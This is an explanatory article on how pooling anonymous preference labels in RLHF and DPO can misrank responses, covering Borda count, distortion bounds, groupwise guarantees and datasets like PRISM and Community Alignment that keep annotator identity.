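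Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count also rewards strategic answers. When C makes up 40% of the pool, if the annotators who favour A falsely reported that C beats B, B's Borda count would fall from 0.67 to 0.43 and A would rank first again.

### What anonymous comparisons can't reveal

A developer who wants to rank responses by their average value to users may not get that ranking from pooled comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of value from seeing the information and 20% gain 10, showing it adds an average of 1.2 units per user. But responses that include it lose 80% of comparisons, so training teaches the chatbot to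 leave it out.

No method can reliably avoid this using anonymous comparisons alone. In the example with A, B and C, suppose the larger group values the responses at 10, 1 and 0, and the smaller group values them at 0, 2 and 1. A is then worth 6 on average and B is worth 1.4. If the larger group's values are 3, 2 and 0 and the smaller group's are 0, 10 and 1, A is worth 1.8 and B is worth 5.2. The labels are identical in both cases because each group still ranks the responses in the same order. Shirali and colleagues prove that the problem remains when annotators choose with Bradley-Terry noise, since the labels don't show who gave them.

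Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooling recovers the ranking by average value when annotators' deviations from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every response. Ordinary noise in judgement may meet this condition, but a split between rich and poor students doesn't, because it affects some responses far more than others.

Anonymous data can't identify the average, but they can show where disagreement is likely. Siththaranjan and colleagues train reward models that output a distribution of scores for each response instead of one number. They tested the method on HH-RLHF, where some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but 53% for the two combined. A developer who saw this drop would know that the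 combined labels follow more than one standard.

The distributions can also make a reward model more cautious. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response above the safe one for 25.1% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. One of the new models did so for 13.4% when it scored each response by the bottom 1% of its distribution. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The researchers didn't train a policy on either reward model.

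### How often the pool changes the ranking

Shirali and colleagues give an example in which a small change in the pool of responses reverses DPO's preference between two of them. Half the annotators value three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half value them at 3, 9 and 4. The first two responses are equally common in the pool. Raising the third response's share from 2% to 4% shifts DPO's preference from the second response to the first, although the second has the higher average value.

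This flip is small. The first response beats the second in 49.8% of comparisons, so the two are almost tied under either pool. Even with DPO's beta at 0.1, the change would move the odds between them by only about 5%. The example shows that the ranking is unstable near a tie. A larger effect would require a larger change in the pool or sharper disagreement.

To see how common such reversals might be, Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center opinion surveys. They estimated how much each political group valued each answer, then calculated Borda counts for different mixtures of answers. Changing the mixture could alter the ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top answer for 136 (9%). For half of the questions with unstable rankings, moving less than 23% of the pool from some answers to others was enough to change the ranking. These are survey answers, not chatbot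 responses, so the percentages are only a rough guide to preference data.

### What a correction requires

Shirali and colleagues take the average reward across user types as the goal and work out what a developer must record to achieve it.

The least demanding correction needs two labels from the same person. DPO treats a pooled win rate as if it came from one annotator with the average score difference. Because the logistic function is curved, this is wrong when people differ, and the error depends mainly on how much they differ. Linking labels from the same person reveals the amount of disagreement. If a population splits 60 to 40 on a pair, two people chosen at random agree 52% of the time, while one person with a firm view gives the same answer every time. Shirali and colleagues train a model to predict such joint answers, use it to estimate the variance, and add a correction to DPO.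 The result is closer to the average-reward policy but still approximate.

An exact method needs a label from every type of user on every pair. With $m$ equally common types whose score differences are $\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_m$, the odds that all of them prefer the first response, as opposed to all preferring the second, are

$$\prod_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\sigma(\Delta_i)}{\sigma(-\Delta_i)} = e^{\Delta_1 + \dots + \Delta_m}$$

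The exponent is $m$ times the average difference, so a version of DPO trained only on unanimous pairs finds the right policy, but it discards most of the labels. If each of ten types is equally likely to prefer either response, independently of the others, all ten agree on average on one pair in 512. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, every loss of this kind that finds the right policy must ignore the pairs on which types disagree.

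They tested the unanimous-pair method by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on HH-RLHF prompts, with three simulated types of annotator who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Agreement with the average reward rose from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO and from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models. But they redrew the simulated labels for each pair until all three types agreed, so the experiment didn't account for the data that would be lost by discarding pairs.

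The more practical remedy is to fit a separate reward model for each type of annotator, average the models' scores, relabel the data with the average, and then run DPO. This uses every label, but the developer must know each annotator's type and train and store several models.

### Distortion

How much do users lose when a developer pools their labels without any correction? Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this with *distortion*:

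$$\text{distortion} = \frac{\text{best average utility of any allowed policy}}{\text{average utility of the trained policy}}$$

Distortion here is a worst-case measure over all possible populations, assuming unlimited comparisons. A policy is allowed if it stays within a set distance of the reference model. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that users could get only half of what was achievable.

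Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma(b(u(x) - u(y)))$. Here $b$ is the Bradley-Terry temperature, which sets how reliably people choose the response they value more. Gölz and colleagues call it beta, but it is unrelated to the beta in DPO, which keeps the trained model close to its reference model.

Some loss is unavoidable when each user gives one anonymous comparison. Suppose $b$ is 4.6, so that a user picks a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time. About 19% of users value one special response at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 81% value the special response at 0 and everything else at 0.1. Every response then beats every other exactly half the time, so no method can identify the special response from the labels, even though its average utility is about 2.3 times that of any other.

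| Method | No limit on distance from the reference model | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | About $b/2$ | About $b/2$ |
| RLHF and DPO | At least about $b$, at most of order $b^2$ | Can grow exponentially with $b$, or without bound for some ways of pairing responses |

These growth rates hold for large $b$. *Nash learning* looks for a policy, without using scores, that no other allowed policy would beat on average in direct comparisons. It extends the maximal-lotteries rule to policies that must stay near a reference model. At $b = 4.6$, its distortion is at most 2.34, which matches the best possible guarantee.

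The exponential result for RLHF comes from a mismatch between the comparisons and the reference model. For example, nearly all comparisons might be between one of two responses and a popular third response that the reference model almost never writes. The scores of the two then depend on how often each beats the third. A tiny minority who strongly like the worse of the two can give it slightly more of these rare wins. Training can't move much probability to the third response without taking the model too far from the reference model, so it shifts probability to the worse of the other two.

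Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), show that this failure isn't inherent in RLHF. When the fitted rewards are capped, distortion in a representative setting grows roughly as $b$ times $B$, where $B$ is an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the data and in the reference model. If both responses in each pair come from the reference model, distortion grows only in proportion to $b$, as it does with Nash learning. Because $B$ is logarithmic, a response 100 times as common in the data as in the reference model gives a $B$ of only 4.6. The paper's lay summary concludes that the loss stays moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. This gives developers another reason to use on-policy data, at least when they plan to pool labels.

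### Guarantees for groups

A high average can hide a group that does badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, October 2026) extends the optimal guarantee to every group on a list drawn up in advance. Groups may overlap, so the same person can count as over 60, a parent and a coffee expert. Each user supplies one comparison and their group memberships.

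The method keeps one distribution over responses for each group and gives each user a weighted mixture of the distributions for their groups. Each new comparison from a user updates the distributions for all of that user's groups. Training separately on every combination of ten groups could require 1,024 policies. With this method, the amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, though it is also inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group. If a group's members share a favourite response that the distance limit allows, that group's distortion approaches 1.

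Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. They also tested it on AI-generated ratings of six answers to "Why is the sky blue?"

| Average distortion for the worst-off group | Coffees | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Group-based method | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning on pooled labels | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| No training, all options equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

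For coffee, pooled training left the worst-off group further from its own best option than serving the four coffees at random would have. It raised the overall average but lowered the average for several groups. Both tests involved choosing among a few fixed options, and neither involved training a language model. The researchers also selected some of the groups because their tastes differed from the average, which favours a method that treats groups differently.

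### Collecting data that preserve disagreement

These methods need information that many datasets discard. The table uses figures from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Community Alignment.

| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
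| Labels linked to individuals | No | Yes | Yes |
| Median conversations per annotator | Unknown | 6 | 26 |
| Prompts with at least ten annotators | None | None | 2,582 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) uses pseudonymous identifiers to link every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. The participants were born in 75 countries and included samples from Britain and the United States matched to census data on age, ethnicity and gender. They described their backgrounds and values in a survey, then talked to language models about anything they liked, about something they valued and about something controversial. They rated up to four opening responses from different models on a sliding scale.

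Kirk and colleagues used the ratings to test whether it matters whom a developer asks. They drew small groups of participants, found the model each group rated highest, and measured how well that model suited other people. Larger samples chose better models, and models chosen only by American men suited the whole American sample less well. In one comparison, models chosen by 100 white Americans suited the population better on average than those chosen by a representative sample of 100 Americans, but suited non-white participants less well. Because the experiment selects among finished models, it measures how recruitment affects the choice of model, not training.

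PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so when their preferences differ, it is hard to tell whether the difference comes from the people or the questions. Community Alignment addresses this by having at least ten people judge the same responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so a developer can see whether a 60% win rate reflects a 60–40 split on one question. Recording only the majority vote would erase that split, so the data should keep the separate votes. Linking many labels to each annotator also helps distinguish people with different tastes from people who answer inconsistently.

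Recruiting a varied panel achieves little if its members must choose between similar responses. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their choices with the responses of 21 language models. The models mostly expressed secular values and individual self-expression, and their English responses covered only 41% of the participants' positions. When a model wrote four responses independently, the set included one with traditional values only 15% of the time on average, so someone who wanted such a response usually couldn't choose it. Making the models' word choices more random didn't reliably help.

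Zhang and colleagues' solution is to have one model write all four responses together, instructed to represent diverse values. This raised the share of sets with a traditional response to 60%. To test the effect on training, they had an AI judge label responses to PRISM prompts according to one value at a time, such as traditional values, and then trained Llama models on the labels. Models trained on independently written responses beat their starting versions only about half the time, even when 21 models had written the responses. Models trained on the deliberately varied responses won about 70% to 90% of the time. Because the same judge labelled the data and scored the results, the test shows that models could learn the contrast but is weaker evidence of how satisfied real users would be.

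Varied responses reveal disagreement, but pooling the resulting labels brings back the problem with Borda count. If the instruction to be diverse produces more responses like C, it can change whether A or B ranks first. A developer who collects such data to learn what different people want should therefore not fit a single score to all of it.

### One model or several

The case for a single pooled model is strongest when people want the same thing and their labels differ mostly because of noise. Most users want a correct answer about a drug interaction, for example, and Shirali and colleagues note that a shared standard of truth or safety can matter more than individual taste. A single policy also works when the developer knows nothing about the person asking. Oko and colleagues show that pooling need not reduce average utility much if the compared responses come from the reference model.

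That case is much weaker for questions of taste and value. In PRISM's American sample, even the most popular model was participants' top choice only 45% of the time when it appeared beside three random others. Averaging also doesn't protect people like the low-income students, whose needs are strong but uncommon. But weighting strong preferences more heavily gives the most extreme users more influence. Shirali and colleagues regard the choice of weights as a social and political question that no training method can settle.

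A developer can settle that question after collecting the data if each label is stored with its annotator's identity. The developer can still pool those labels later, but can't reliably separate labels that were collected anonymously. Keeping identities creates a privacy risk, particularly when people have discussed religion, abortion or their families, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that pseudonyms don't remove it.
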